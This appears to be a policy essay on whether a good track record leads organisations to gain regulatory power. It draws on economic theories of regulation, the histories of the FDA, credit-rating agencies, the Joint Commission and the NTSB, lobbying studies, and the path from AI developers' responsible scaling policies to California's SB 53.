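*Global Governance Unbound* (2024) analyses 3,571 papers that IMF staff published between 2004 and 2018, and finds that their subjects broadened moderately to include climate change and gender equality, at the expense of research on the IMF's core tasks. Lending shifted too, with larger and more frequent loans in recent years to countries that improved on gender equality or suffered more damaging climate disasters. The paper attributes these changes to staff who want to make a difference and leaders who want to make their mark. It adds that expansion is hard to undo because staff who become experts in a new area will defend it. Still, writing about climate change is very different from imposing rules on it, and the staff may simply have followed governments' growing interest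 in these subjects.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has made a related argument that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that increase its power, whatever its motives.

### Firms that gain from costly rules

A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Suppose a law requires a safety check for each customer, which costs a large company $1 and its smaller rivals $2. If the rivals raise their prices by $1.50 to recover part of the cost, the large company can do the same without losing customers to them. It then gains 50 cents per customer, as long as few people stop buying altogether. The large company can benefit even if its rivals stay in business. In general, such a rule benefits a company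 if it raises the price the company can charge at its existing level of sales by more than it raises the company's average cost.

Many of the costs of a safety law don't depend on the number of customers. A company needs a compliance team and a set of tests whether it has a thousand users or a billion. Fixed costs like these give firms little reason to change their prices straight away, but they affect which firms can afford to enter the market and stay in it. A law that costs every AI developer $20 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue from a firm with revenue of $20 billion and 3.3% from a firm with $600 million. If the smaller firm normally keeps a tenth of its revenue as profit, the law would take a third of that profit.

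People who favour safety rules usually reply that lawmakers can exempt small firms, as state AI laws do with revenue thresholds. This works well for start-ups. If the law exempts firms with revenue under $500 million, a start-up with $100 million pays nothing. But a firm with $600 million still pays 3.3% of its revenue, and it is probably a more immediate threat to the largest firm than the start-up is. A firm just below the threshold also has a reason to stay there, since crossing it would cost about 4% of its revenue. An exempt firm may still have to pay for the tests if its customers demand them.

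Established firms may also be better placed to influence the details of the rules. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that a badly designed technology law concentrates its benefits on a few established firms and spreads its burden thinly across everyone else, so those firms have more reason to lobby. It also warns that early rules may lock in early designs. A company whose designs came first would presumably welcome this.

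Almost any safety rule costs small firms proportionally more, even one that saves many lives, so a large firm's support for a rule is weak evidence of whether it wants to improve safety or raise its rivals' costs. Better evidence would be its response to proposals that help rivals without reducing safety, such as public money to pay for small developers' tests. A firm that wants to raise its rivals' costs would be expected to oppose them.

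### Bootleggers and Baptists

Companies that gain from a rule often have allies who don't care about their profits. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle gave the example of laws in the American South that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because their legal competitors had to shut for the day. A politician could please both groups with one vote and give only the Baptists' reasons in public.

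In Yandle's account, the campaigners make the rule respectable, and the businesses that profit from it can supply money and political help. The campaigners may also care more about getting a rule than about its form, in which case the businesses can settle the details. This suggests that a company will ask for a rule that campaigners can defend on moral grounds but whose less visible clauses favour the company. A single AI company may contain both groups, with employees who sincerely fear what its models could do and investors who would profit from a law against its competitors.

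The alliance isn't evidence for or against the rule. Whether closing the shops on Sundays reduced the harm from drinking doesn't depend on who profited. Somebody profits from nearly every law, so a determined critic can find a bootlegger behind almost any of them. Campaigners also don't always leave the details to business. The campaign group Encode, for example, attacked Anthropic's draft bill. Cases where campaigners and companies want different versions of the same clause are more informative, because we can see which version the company backs and which one lawmakers adopt.

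### Sharing the cost of safety

A company may want rules for its competitors because it already bears a cost that they avoid. Suppose two AI developers each decide whether to test their models thoroughly, at a cost of 10. If only one tests, the other releases its model sooner and takes business worth 5 from it. Each developer that skips the tests also creates a risk of an accident that would damage the whole industry, and this risk costs each company 8 on average. One company's results are as follows.

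| | Its rival tests | Its rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| It tests | −10 | −23 |
| It skips the tests | −3 | −16 |

The company is better off by 7 if it skips the tests, whatever its rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both skip them and each loses 16. If both had tested, each would have lost only 10, so a law requiring the tests would help them both. A company that would test out of conviction, even if its rival didn't, would gain more from the law, since its result would improve from −23 to −10. The rival that had skipped the tests would go from −3 to −10, and might well complain that the law was an attack on competition.

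A company that mainly wants to share the cost of safety wants rules that bind its competitors, and so does a company that hopes to raise their costs. But the first company should want duties to depend on how dangerous a model is, and it should accept outside checks on its own conduct. Even then, its request for mandatory safety tests doesn't show that the tests work, because it may sincerely believe in the tests it already runs and be wrong about them.

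### Writing an expected rule first

A company that expects regulation anyway may prefer to write the rule itself. Suppose a strict law would cost it $100 million and a mild one $20 million. The company would prefer no law at all, but if it thinks the strict law has more than a 20% chance of passing and the mild law would prevent this, the mild law is cheaper on average. Its support for the mild law therefore doesn't show that its leaders have come to favour regulation.

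A company with this motive should start drafting a law when the threat of a stricter one grows and lose interest when the threat recedes. It should also ask for its law to preempt stricter ones, since otherwise it might have to comply with both. When the company starts asking is weak evidence of its motive, because an accident that makes a strict law more likely may also convince the company's leaders that their industry needs regulation. Whether they keep asking for it after public attention has moved on is better evidence.

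### What each motive predicts

An organisation can have several of these motives at once, and many requests fit more than one. It therefore helps to look for conduct that a motive makes unlikely, as well as the requests it makes likely.

| Motive | What the organisation should ask for | What would count against this motive |
|---|---|---|
| A larger budget | New duties that bring money and staff, and no competing agency | It refuses a well-funded task |
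| Autonomy | Less oversight, and no tasks that could damage its reputation | It seeks a risky task that brings closer supervision |
| Control of a professional field | Licences or accreditation that reserve the work for its members | It supports opening the work to outsiders who get good results |
| A mission | Power over whatever seems to cause the problem, even after a failure | It gives up a power that still seems useful to its aim |
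| Raising rivals' costs | Duties that it can meet more cheaply than its rivals can | It supports help for rivals that would leave safety unchanged |
| Profiting from a moral campaign | A rule that campaigners can defend, with details that favour the company | It backs the campaigners' version of clauses that cost it money |
| Sharing the cost of safety | Duties that depend on a model's danger and bind the company too | It seeks an exemption for its own equally dangerous models |
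| Writing an expected rule first | A mild law that preempts stricter ones, while the threat of those is high | It keeps asking for strict rules after the threat has faded |

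## Has the pattern appeared in other fields?

AI companies have been trying to shape rules for only a few years, too short a time to show how much influence a good record brings in the long run. Older fields have longer histories. In the United States, a drug regulator, a group of companies that rate bonds, and a private hospital inspector each built a strong record and then gained authority over others. A board that investigates transport accidents also built one but never gained the power to make rules.

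| | Earlier success | Authority that followed | Who wanted it | Crisis in between | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and Drug Administration | Tracking down a poisonous medicine; keeping thalidomide off the market | Power to block unsafe drugs (1938), then ineffective ones (1962) | The agency and its allies in Congress | Yes, both times | Its reputation fell, but it kept its powers |
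| Credit-rating agencies | Decades of bond ratings that investors trusted | A formal role in federal financial rules (1975) | Mainly the regulators | Brokerage failures around 1970 | Congress ordered ratings out of federal rules in 2010 |
| Joint Commission | Voluntary hospital inspections | Its approval let hospitals into Medicare (1965) | Congress, with hospitals and doctors | No, but there was a tight deadline | Congress ended its special status in 2008 |
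| National Transportation Safety Board | Respected accident investigations | No power to make rules | – | Many | It still only recommends |

### The Food and Drug Administration

Federal drug regulation began in 1906 with a law against impure and falsely labelled medicines. The government chemists who enforced it, whose bureau became the FDA in 1930, could not stop a company from selling a new drug. The American Medical Association (AMA), a private body and the main organisation of American doctors, came closer to doing so. In 1905 it set up a council that gave a seal of approval to drugs the council considered safe and effective, and the AMA's influential journal refused advertisements for drugs the council judged unsafe. According to Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Carpenter's history of the FDA, federal regulators often relied on the council's analysis. In Green's terms,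 the AMA had entrepreneurial authority.

By the early 1930s, FDA officials were campaigning for stronger powers. A bill nearly passed during Franklin Roosevelt's first term, but drug makers lobbied successfully against it. In the autumn of 1937, a company began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous liquid, and more than 100 people died. No law had required the company to test it. The FDA could seize the bottles only because the name was false, since an elixir was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none. FDA inspectors raced across the country to find the bottles, and Asterisk credits the inspectors with preventing many more deaths.

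FDA officials used the deaths to argue that the government should license every new drug. The press had at first played the story down as one about black patients in the South, although the victims were more varied. Public sympathy grew after the Secretary of Agriculture, whose department included the FDA, distributed photographs of a six-year-old white girl who had died. In 1938 Congress gave the FDA the power to keep a new drug off the market until it had reviewed the drug's safety.

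The second expansion followed a similar course. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already in use in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept asking for better evidence of its safety, and the company never got approval. Doctors in Europe then linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children. Meanwhile, a bill that the FDA had helped draft was struggling in Congress. In July 1962 The Washington Post published an article about Kelsey as the heroine who had kept thalidomide off the US market. According to Asterisk, which follows Carpenter's account, the Senate subcommittee behind the bill had leaked the story. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and Congress passed the bill in October.

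The 1962 law let the FDA require proof that a drug works, in addition to proof that it is safe. Admiration for Kelsey helped the agency win this power, but she had stopped thalidomide on safety grounds, using power the agency already had. Her success was good evidence that the FDA could judge safety, but much weaker evidence that it should judge effectiveness, which many doctors regarded as a matter for them.

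Carpenter argues that the FDA and its allies, more than the disasters, were the main cause of both laws. They did have the bills ready and managed the publicity, but both bills had been in trouble until the disasters, so good management alone probably would not have passed them. In Britain, companies sold thalidomide and no regulator could claim to have stopped it. The government still set up a committee in 1963 to review the safety of new drugs, and Parliament passed a licensing law in 1968. A crisis was therefore enough to bring stricter rules without a regulator's success. The FDA's record may have mattered more in deciding who would apply the rules and how far they would reach.

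The AMA doesn't fit well with the claim that a good record brings influence. It had been judging drugs for three decades by 1937, and it was the first to report the poisonings. But Congress gave the new power to the FDA, and the AMA eventually abandoned its seal of approval. Its influence seems to have depended partly on the government not judging drugs itself, as the third rival explanation in the opening section predicts.

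Over the following decades, the FDA's influence spread well beyond its legal powers. Carpenter writes that regulators in dozens of countries model themselves on it or define themselves against it. Though the agency was admired, Congress restricted its control over dietary supplements in 1994, and in 2000 the Supreme Court rejected its claim that existing law let it regulate tobacco.

The FDA's reputation then fell. In 2000, 61% of Americans thought the agency did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective. In 2006, after the withdrawal of the painkiller Vioxx, 36% did. Yet in 2009 Congress gave the agency the authority over tobacco that the court had denied it. Supporters of the reputation theory can reply that the agency was still the obvious body for the job. If so, its existing position, rather than its popularity, helped it gain power.

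### Credit-rating agencies

A credit-rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. John Moody began publishing ratings of railroad bonds in 1909, and investors bought his manuals because they had no easy way to check the railroads themselves. Several competitors followed. Nobody had to use their ratings until the 1930s, when federal bank regulators started to rely on them. From 1936 the regulators restricted banks' purchases of bonds that the recognised rating manuals classed as speculative.

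The agencies gained a more formal role in 1975, after many brokerage firms had failed around 1970. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, rewrote its rule on how much capital brokers must hold. The new rule let brokers hold less capital against bonds with good ratings from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization". The SEC did not define the phrase, but its staff accepted Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. Under the version in force before the 2008 financial crisis, a broker with $100 million of corporate bonds had to deduct at most $9 million from its capital if two recognised agencies had rated the bonds investment grade. Without those ratings, the deduction was usually $15 million or more. Regulators of banks, insurers and money-market funds used ratings in similar ways.

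Regulators were the main force behind this arrangement. The agencies' record mattered, but regulators also needed a measure of risk that they did not have to produce themselves, and the agencies already sold one. The arrangement made it harder to tell whether the ratings were any good. In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999), the legal scholar Frank Partnoy argued that agencies were selling "regulatory licenses". A borrower would pay for a good rating even if investors learned nothing from it, because the rating made the bond cheaper for regulated firms to hold. The agencies' sales could therefore grow even if their ratings got worse.

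The official role also protected the three agencies from competition. The SEC recognised only four more firms over the next 25 years, and mergers had brought the number back to three by the end of 2000. The agencies rated the energy company Enron as investment grade until days before its bankruptcy in 2001, but suffered few consequences at first. In 2006 Congress made it easier for new agencies to gain recognition, but barred the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings.

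The rating agencies' worst failure was in rating bonds backed by home loans. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the 2008 crisis, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Of those rated that highly in 2006, 83% were later downgraded. The agencies had built their reputation mostly on corporate and government bonds, and complex mortgage securities were a newer and different problem. The banks that assembled these securities also chose and paid the agencies, so the agencies could lose business by being strict. Regulators had relied on a record that didn't show whether the agencies could rate these securities accurately or would do so honestly.

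In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act ordered federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules. The SEC removed them from its rule on brokers' capital at the end of 2013. But the three largest rating agencies kept more than 90% of the market, partly because private contracts and investment funds still relied on their ratings. The Federal Reserve also used ratings from the major agencies to decide which companies qualified for the emergency programme it set up in March 2020 to buy corporate debt.

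These agencies come close to the test case proposed in the opening section, an organisation that loses its good reputation but keeps its size and money. They lost much of their formal role but kept most of their influence over borrowers. A good reputation had probably helped them gain that influence, but habit, contracts and the lack of an accepted substitute were enough to preserve it.

### The Joint Commission

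American surgeons began inspecting hospitals in 1918 because standards of care were often very poor. Only 89 of the 692 larger hospitals in their first survey met a short list of minimum requirements. The surgeons' association reportedly burned the results to keep them from the press. Hospitals improved over the following decades, and in 1951 the association joined other groups of doctors and hospitals to form what is now the Joint Commission, which accredited hospitals that volunteered for inspection and met its standards.

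Congress created Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, in 1965. Payments to hospitals were due to start less than a year after the law passed, so the government needed a quick way to decide which hospitals were good enough. It also needed the cooperation of doctors, many of whom had opposed the programme. The law named the commission and treated hospitals with its accreditation as meeting nearly all of Medicare's health and safety conditions. It also barred the government from setting standards higher than the commission's.

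Medicare officials could not approve the commission or withdraw its status, so this delegated authority lacked the supervision we would expect from Green's theory. The commission also represented the professions and institutions it inspected. Its record made the choice defensible, but Medicare's deadline and politics would have favoured almost any accreditor that hospitals already accepted. No hospital disaster prompted the decision, so a crisis isn't always necessary for a body to gain this kind of authority.

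In 1972 Congress let the government set higher standards and check the commission's work, but the commission kept its special status. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the results of such checks in *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (2004). State inspectors had found serious deficiencies at 157 of the 500 accredited hospitals they visited, and the commission had found no such deficiencies at 123 of those 157. Inspections at different times can produce different results, but a miss rate of 78% is hard to explain that way.

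A law passed in 2008 ended the automatic status the commission had held for more than four decades and required it to apply to Medicare for approval like any other accreditor. Medicare approved it, and it still accredits most American hospitals.

It is less clear whether the organisation's accreditation improves care. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam et al., 2018) used records of more than four million patients to compare accredited hospitals with those that state agencies inspect instead. For common medical conditions, 10.2% of patients at accredited hospitals died within 30 days, against 10.6% at the others, a difference that the researchers did not treat as statistically significant. Hospitals choose whether to seek accreditation, so even this small gap may reflect existing differences between hospitals that apply and those that don't. An organisation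 can evidently keep authority for a long time without strong evidence that its approval means better results.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and the most serious ones on railways, roads and water. It finds the probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to adopt them. The Federal Aviation Administration sets binding rules for airlines, and the Federal Railroad Administration does so for railways.

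The NTSB has not gained the authority to write safety rules, even though its record makes it a good candidate. Investigators abroad respect its work, and air travel has become much safer since it was founded in 1967. Congress has also had many opportunities to give it more power, because the board acts after fatal accidents. But Congress has kept investigation and rule-writing separate. Until 1958, the Civil Aeronautics Board did both. Congress moved the rule-writing elsewhere that year, and in 1974 it separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation because investigators may have to criticise regulators and should not depend on them. If the NTSB wrote rules, it would sometimes have to investigate whether its own rules had caused a crash.

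The board has considerable influence even though it has no power over anyone. The Department of Transportation must answer each recommendation it receives from the board within 90 days and explain any refusal. By its own count, the board has made over 15,000 recommendations, and regulators, companies and others have adopted more than 80% of them. That figure may overstate its influence, because the board decides what to recommend and whether a response is acceptable, and it counts some cases where the recipient did something different from what it had asked. The figure also gives a change to a checklist the same weight as a new system for every railway.

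Adoption can also take decades. After a train collision in Connecticut in 1969, the board recommended automatic systems that could stop a train when its driver failed to. Congress finally required them on many lines in 2008, weeks after a collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020. It took a disaster to change the law, but when Congress wanted a remedy, the board had already proposed one and had decades of investigations to support it.

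The NTSB is therefore a counterexample to the claim that success brings formal authority, but not to the weaker claim that it brings influence. Its lack of power may even make it more persuasive, because a railway company that disputes its findings cannot easily accuse it of trying to expand its own jurisdiction.

### Does Congress reward agencies that perform well?

Histories like these cannot show how often a good record leads to more authority. A statistical study can compare many organisations at once, including those that nobody writes books about. One such study, MacDonald and Franko's *Bureaucratic Capacity and Bureaucratic Discretion* (2007), found that Congress leaves more discretion to agencies with high performance grades, which is the finding Guo cites. Those grades mostly measured how well an agency was managed, which may differ from how much good it did.

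The main difficulty is that lawmakers limit agencies for reasons unrelated to performance. In *Lawmakers’ Preferences for Bureaucratic Discretion*, MacDonald (2009) examined the amendments that senators offered to two major bills, the 1990 clean air bill and the 1996 telecommunications bill. Of 307 amendments, 104 would have reduced the discretion of the agency in charge. Senators sponsored more of these when they disagreed more with the committee that oversaw the agency, apparently because they feared the committee would push the agency towards decisions they disliked. MacDonald chose these bills because senators fought over them at length, and he accepts that they don't represent legislation in general.

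Bolton and Thrower study whole laws instead of individual senators. They define discretion as the authority that Congress grants minus the constraints it attaches, and find that agencies get more of it when Congress and the president are ideologically closer. An election could therefore change an agency's discretion even if the agency's performance stayed the same. If agencies with political allies also get more resources and manage themselves better as a result, agencies with good grades would tend to have wide discretion even if lawmakers never looked at the grades.

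The evidence on budgets is slightly clearer. In the 2000s the White House budget office scored federal programmes with a tool called PART. Gilmour and Lewis (2006), in *Assessing Performance Budgeting at OMB*, found that programmes with higher scores tended to receive better recommendations in the president's 2005 budget, after accounting for the programmes' politics. The effect was stronger for small and medium-sized programmes than for large ones, possibly because large programmes have enough supporters to protect them whatever their scores.

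But the president's budget is only a proposal, and Congress seemed unimpressed by the scores. Center for Effective Government's *Appropriators Agree* (2006) quotes John Scofield, a spokesman for the House committee that writes spending bills, who said it was "nice to get a cute little number" but that PART tended to be an excuse to cut Congress's priorities. He expected lawmakers to rely on agencies' own justifications instead. So an agency's performance can influence the officials who measure it without influencing the lawmakers who set its budget. More money also gives an agency no more power over outsiders unless somebody changes its mandate.

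### Why firms that lobby keep lobbying

The best data on companies concern lobbying, which shows that a firm sought influence but not that it obtained any. Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra (2013), in *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying*, followed 3,260 publicly traded American companies from 1998 to 2006. Only about 10% of them lobbied the federal government in any of those years. But 92% of firms that lobbied in one year did so again in the next, and these continuing lobbyists accounted for 96% of the companies' total lobbying expenditure in a typical year.

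One explanation is that starting to lobby is expensive. A firm must find good lobbyists, teach them its business, and work out whom to approach. Suppose this costs 100, and lobbying then costs 50 a year. Lobbying brings the firm 80 in a busy year, when Congress is considering a bill that affects it, and 30 in a quiet year. A firm that has never lobbied would lose 70 by entering for one busy year, so it stays out. A firm that has already paid the entry cost loses 20 by lobbying through a quiet year, but it carries on if it expects to gain 30 in a busy year that follows. Firms may also have another reason to continue if they get better at lobbying as they build relationships.

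Firms might also keep lobbying because they always have something to lobby about. Kerr and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by accounting for lasting differences between firms and for changes in their sales, employment and research spending. In one model, having lobbied in the previous year raised the probability of lobbying by 65 percentage points. In another, which tends to understate the effect, the increase was 44 points. These methods rest on assumptions about what else might make a firm keep lobbying, but several gave similar results.

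A cut in H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreign workers, provided a separate test. The annual limit fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004. Congress had set the date years earlier, so firms' lobbying in 2004 could not have caused the cut. Among 171 large firms that did a lot of research, the share lobbying on skilled immigration rose from 6% in 2003 to 12% in 2004. All of the firms lobbying on it in 2004 had lobbied on some issue the year before, but only half had lobbied on skilled immigration. Firms that had not lobbied at all in the previous three years almost never started, even when they depended heavily on the visas. In the full sample of 3,260 firms, only Nike did.

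The result suggests that when an issue suddenly becomes urgent, the companies that speak up are mostly those that already have lobbyists. An AI company that had opened a Washington office before the incidents of 2026 would have had this advantage over one that had not, whatever their safety records. An observer who sees lawmakers repeatedly hearing from the same firms might therefore credit the firms' past successes for attention that came from their past political activity.

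The firms that lobbied were also larger, with about four times the sales of those that didn't. Size mattered more for whether a firm lobbied than for how much it spent, which fits the idea that lobbying has an entry cost only large firms find worth paying. But some firms are large because they make good products, so a link between size and lobbying doesn't rule out a link between merit and lobbying.

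### What happens to lobbying after a merger

Mergers help separate the two because a company can grow overnight by buying another, without having made anything better. In *Political Power and Market Power*, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024) used data on lobbying, campaign contributions and mergers from 1999 to 2017. They grouped about 15,000 companies into some 12,000 "composite firms", each made up of companies that eventually merged with one another. If two companies merged in 2008, for example, they added the companies' lobbying together both before and after the merger, so the merged company couldn't appear to lobby more simply because it combined two budgets. They also accounted for the composite firm's total revenue.

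After the average merger, lobbying spending was $70,000 to $180,000 higher per six-month period, or about 15% to 35% of what merging firms typically spent. In the main comparison, the chance that a firm had started its own lobbying team rose by about 1.5 percentage points, a noticeable change given that only 8% of firms lobbied at all at the beginning of the period. Campaign contributions also rose, but less consistently. Lobbying increased more when the merging companies were large and when they belonged to the same industry.

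The study's theory is that competition reduces what an industry gains from a favourable rule. Suppose the first unit of a product is worth 12 more to customers than it costs to make, and each further unit is worth 1 less than the one before. In the researchers' model, two competing firms with identical products would earn 16 each, or 32 together, while a single merged firm would earn 36. Suppose a rule that keeps out foreign products then raises the 12 to 15. The two firms' combined profit rises by 18, to 50, but the merged firm's rises by 20.25, to 56.25. With nine competing firms, the industry would gain only about 7.3. So the fewer competitors there are, the more the industry can afford to spend on getting the rule.

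Some other factor could lead a firm both to merge and to lobby, so Cowgill and colleagues also used waves of mergers across the economy to predict which firms would merge. The estimated effects were larger with this method. They found little sign that firms had increased their lobbying beforehand to get the merger approved. Even so, they call their results "far from conclusive". They also cite a 2023 study by McCarty and Shahshahani that found no strong industry-level relationship between economic concentration and lobbying concentration.

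If the merger results hold up, a firm doesn't need to succeed to become more politically active. It can lobby more after buying a rival, even if neither company's products have improved. But the study doesn't measure whether the extra lobbying changed any rule. Cowgill and colleagues also point out that rules with industry support can help consumers, as some safety standards may, so more lobbying doesn't always mean more harm.

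### Selected cases, crises and size

The FDA and the rating agencies are famous largely because they became powerful, so they are a poor sample for estimating how often success leads to power. Suppose 200 organisations have good records and 20 of them gain authority over others. If only 2 of 200 organisations with mediocre records gain it, a good record makes the outcome ten times as likely. If 20 of the mediocre ones gain it too, a good record makes no difference. In both cases, histories of the 20 organisations with good records that gained authority would describe early achievements, growing respect and new powers, and readers would assume that each led to the next.

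Including the NTSB and the AMA's drug council helps a little, since both had good records and neither gained the power to make rules. But the examples were still hand-picked, and a critic could find a dozen more on either side. A better study would start from a list made before the outcome was known, such as every organisation that testified to Congress about drug safety in the early 1930s, and count how many later gained a role. Researchers would also have to judge each organisation's record without knowing what became of it, which is difficult because people tend to remember a powerful organisation's early work as better than it seemed at the time.

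Crises may explain when rules change as well as past success does. The FDA's bills were failing until people died or were born with severe disabilities, and the railways fitted automatic braking only after Congress reacted to a fatal collision. An organisation's record seems to have had more effect on whose proposal lawmakers used. This is uncertain too, because the organisations with good records usually also had a draft ready. To separate the effect of the record from that of the draft, we would need a crisis in which a respected body had no proposal and a less respected one did. The AMA in 1937 is a partial example, because it was respected but, unlike the FDA, was not asking for the power to license drugs.

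Among companies, size also complicates the pattern. Kerr and colleagues show that large firms are more likely to lobby and that firms already lobbying respond first to a new issue. Cowgill and colleagues show that lobbying can grow after a merger. Neither study measures the quality of a firm's past work, so neither rules out that lawmakers also listen more closely to firms with good records.

The evidence for public agencies is a little more favourable to the claim. Studies by MacDonald and Franko and by Gilmour and Lewis found that better-rated agencies and programmes received somewhat better treatment, though only in discretion and budgets. The private bodies in these histories gained authority when a government needed a judgement it could not easily make itself and they already had one to offer. A good record made them acceptable, but it isn't clear that the best record would have won,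 because the government held no real contest in either case.

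## How did developers' own safety policies become rules for the industry?

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to hold back more capable AI models until it had safeguards to match. Two years later California enacted SB 53, which requires every large frontier developer to publish a policy of roughly this kind and follow it. The texts at each step in between are public, so we can check what lawmakers copied, added and left out.

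### An evaluator's idea

The idea took shape outside the companies. In 2023 ARC Evals, a small non-profit that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and now calls itself METR, was consulting several parties about what it called responsible scaling policies. "Scaling" here means making models more capable. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes such a policy as a statement of which capabilities a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and of when it would be too dangerous to continue until the protections improve. A good policy would have five parts:

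- limits, meaning the test results that would show it is unsafe to go on;
- protections, meaning the measures needed to contain the risk;
- evaluation, meaning procedures for spotting the warning signs in time;
- response, meaning a readiness to pause if a model passes a limit and the protections can't catch up;
- accountability, meaning ways for outsiders to check all this, and no rushed or hidden changes to the policy.

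If tests showed that a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, the developer would have to make sure that users couldn't get this help and that nobody could steal the model and remove its restrictions. If users could still get the help, the developer would have to withhold the model from everyone, including its own staff. A developer that couldn't protect the model from theft would have to stop developing models with such abilities until its security improved.

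METR expected voluntary promises to be too weak on their own, and wrote that it had designed the policies for companies rather than for policymakers. (It reworded this passage a month later, after readers worried that it was offering the policies as a substitute for regulation.) But it hoped that companies would work out the practical details, and that regulators could later draw on their procedures and hire their staff. It also suggested that a developer could continue past its limits if less careful rivals were racing ahead, provided it had pressed hard for regulation and openly admitted that its own work was no longer safe.

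### From one company to sixteen

Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's explanation appeared. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. OpenAI followed in December with a framework that rated models from low to critical risk and allowed the release of only those rated medium or lower with safeguards in place. Google DeepMind published its version in May 2024, defining "critical capability levels". By 2025, one of these covered models that could cut the cost of a major cyberattack by a factor of ten or more.

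When it revised its safety policy in early 2026, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies would copy one another's safeguards and these would become industry standards or inform laws. It counts this as a success because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks "within a few months". That is fair for OpenAI, but Google DeepMind took eight months. Governments were also pressing the companies by then. The White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from them in July 2023, and the British government asked them to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before a second summit, in Seoul, where it promised to have one.

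At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework setting out the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Within eight months, one company's policy had become a promise by most of the leading developers, although nobody could penalise a company that broke it.

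### What the developers asked for

OpenAI first asked for much more than this. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable AI systems and revoke the licences of companies that failed to meet safety standards. He also wanted tests for dangerous capabilities and audits by independent experts. Microsoft proposed licensing that year too, according to Pielemeier and colleagues. No American legislature has adopted licensing.

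OpenAI's later requests were milder. In August 2024 it opposed California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, arguing that such rules should be federal. In March 2025 it asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. That August it asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. By late 2026 it saw a larger role for state laws. Pielemeier and colleagues describe its "reverse federalism", in which state laws would lead to an eventual national standard, and each would require a public safety framework, incident reports and independent audits.

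These positions are less inconsistent than they look, because OpenAI preferred national rules throughout. But the company asked for a licensing agency when no law was expected, and for lighter regulation once states had bills ready. This shift would make sense if OpenAI wanted to head off a strict law, but also if it sincerely disliked having to follow fifty different laws.

In Claude's constitution, which describes how its AI model should behave, Anthropic presents itself as betting that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave that position to others. It also says that commercial success gives it more influence over policy and industry norms. Once Anthropic joined policy discussions, its scaling policy gave it something to propose.

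SB 1047 was the first real test of this theory. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1047 would have covered models that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training, be able to shut the model down completely, and hire an outside auditor. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

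In July 2024, Anthropic declined to support SB 1047 as it stood and asked for changes, including dropping the planned regulatory division and narrowing the powers to sue developers before any harm had occurred. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, accepted several of these changes in August and publicly credited Anthropic, calling it a leader in both innovation and safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed it in September. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, writes that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047 and then endorsed the far weaker SB 53, but leaves out the amendments and Amodei's letter.

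The episode partly supports Anthropic's theory. The company asked for specific changes that earlier drafts lacked, and Wiener, the bill's author, added them and credited the company. He praised Anthropic's technology and its safety work together, so his compliment doesn't show which kind of success mattered. He also had a practical reason to accommodate a developer that might support the bill, because OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Anthropic's changes never became law because the bill was vetoed. The three companies got the result they wanted, but they may not have caused the veto, since members of Congress and investors had also opposed the bill.

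### From the veto to the statutes

Newsom wrote in his veto message that safety protocols "must be adopted", but that rules should rest on evidence about what AI systems can do. He asked three academics and policy experts to lead a working group, which wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report recommended a policy of "trust but verify", with public disclosure by developers, outside evaluation, whistleblower protections, and a system for reporting incidents. A month after the group finished, Wiener rewrote SB 53, a bill already before the legislature, to incorporate its findings (MultiState, *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*). Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

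Meanwhile the European Union was working out how to apply its AI Act to general-purpose models. Lawmakers had added rules for these models late in the Act's negotiation (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice that sets out in detail how developers can comply, and the European Commission published it in July 2025.

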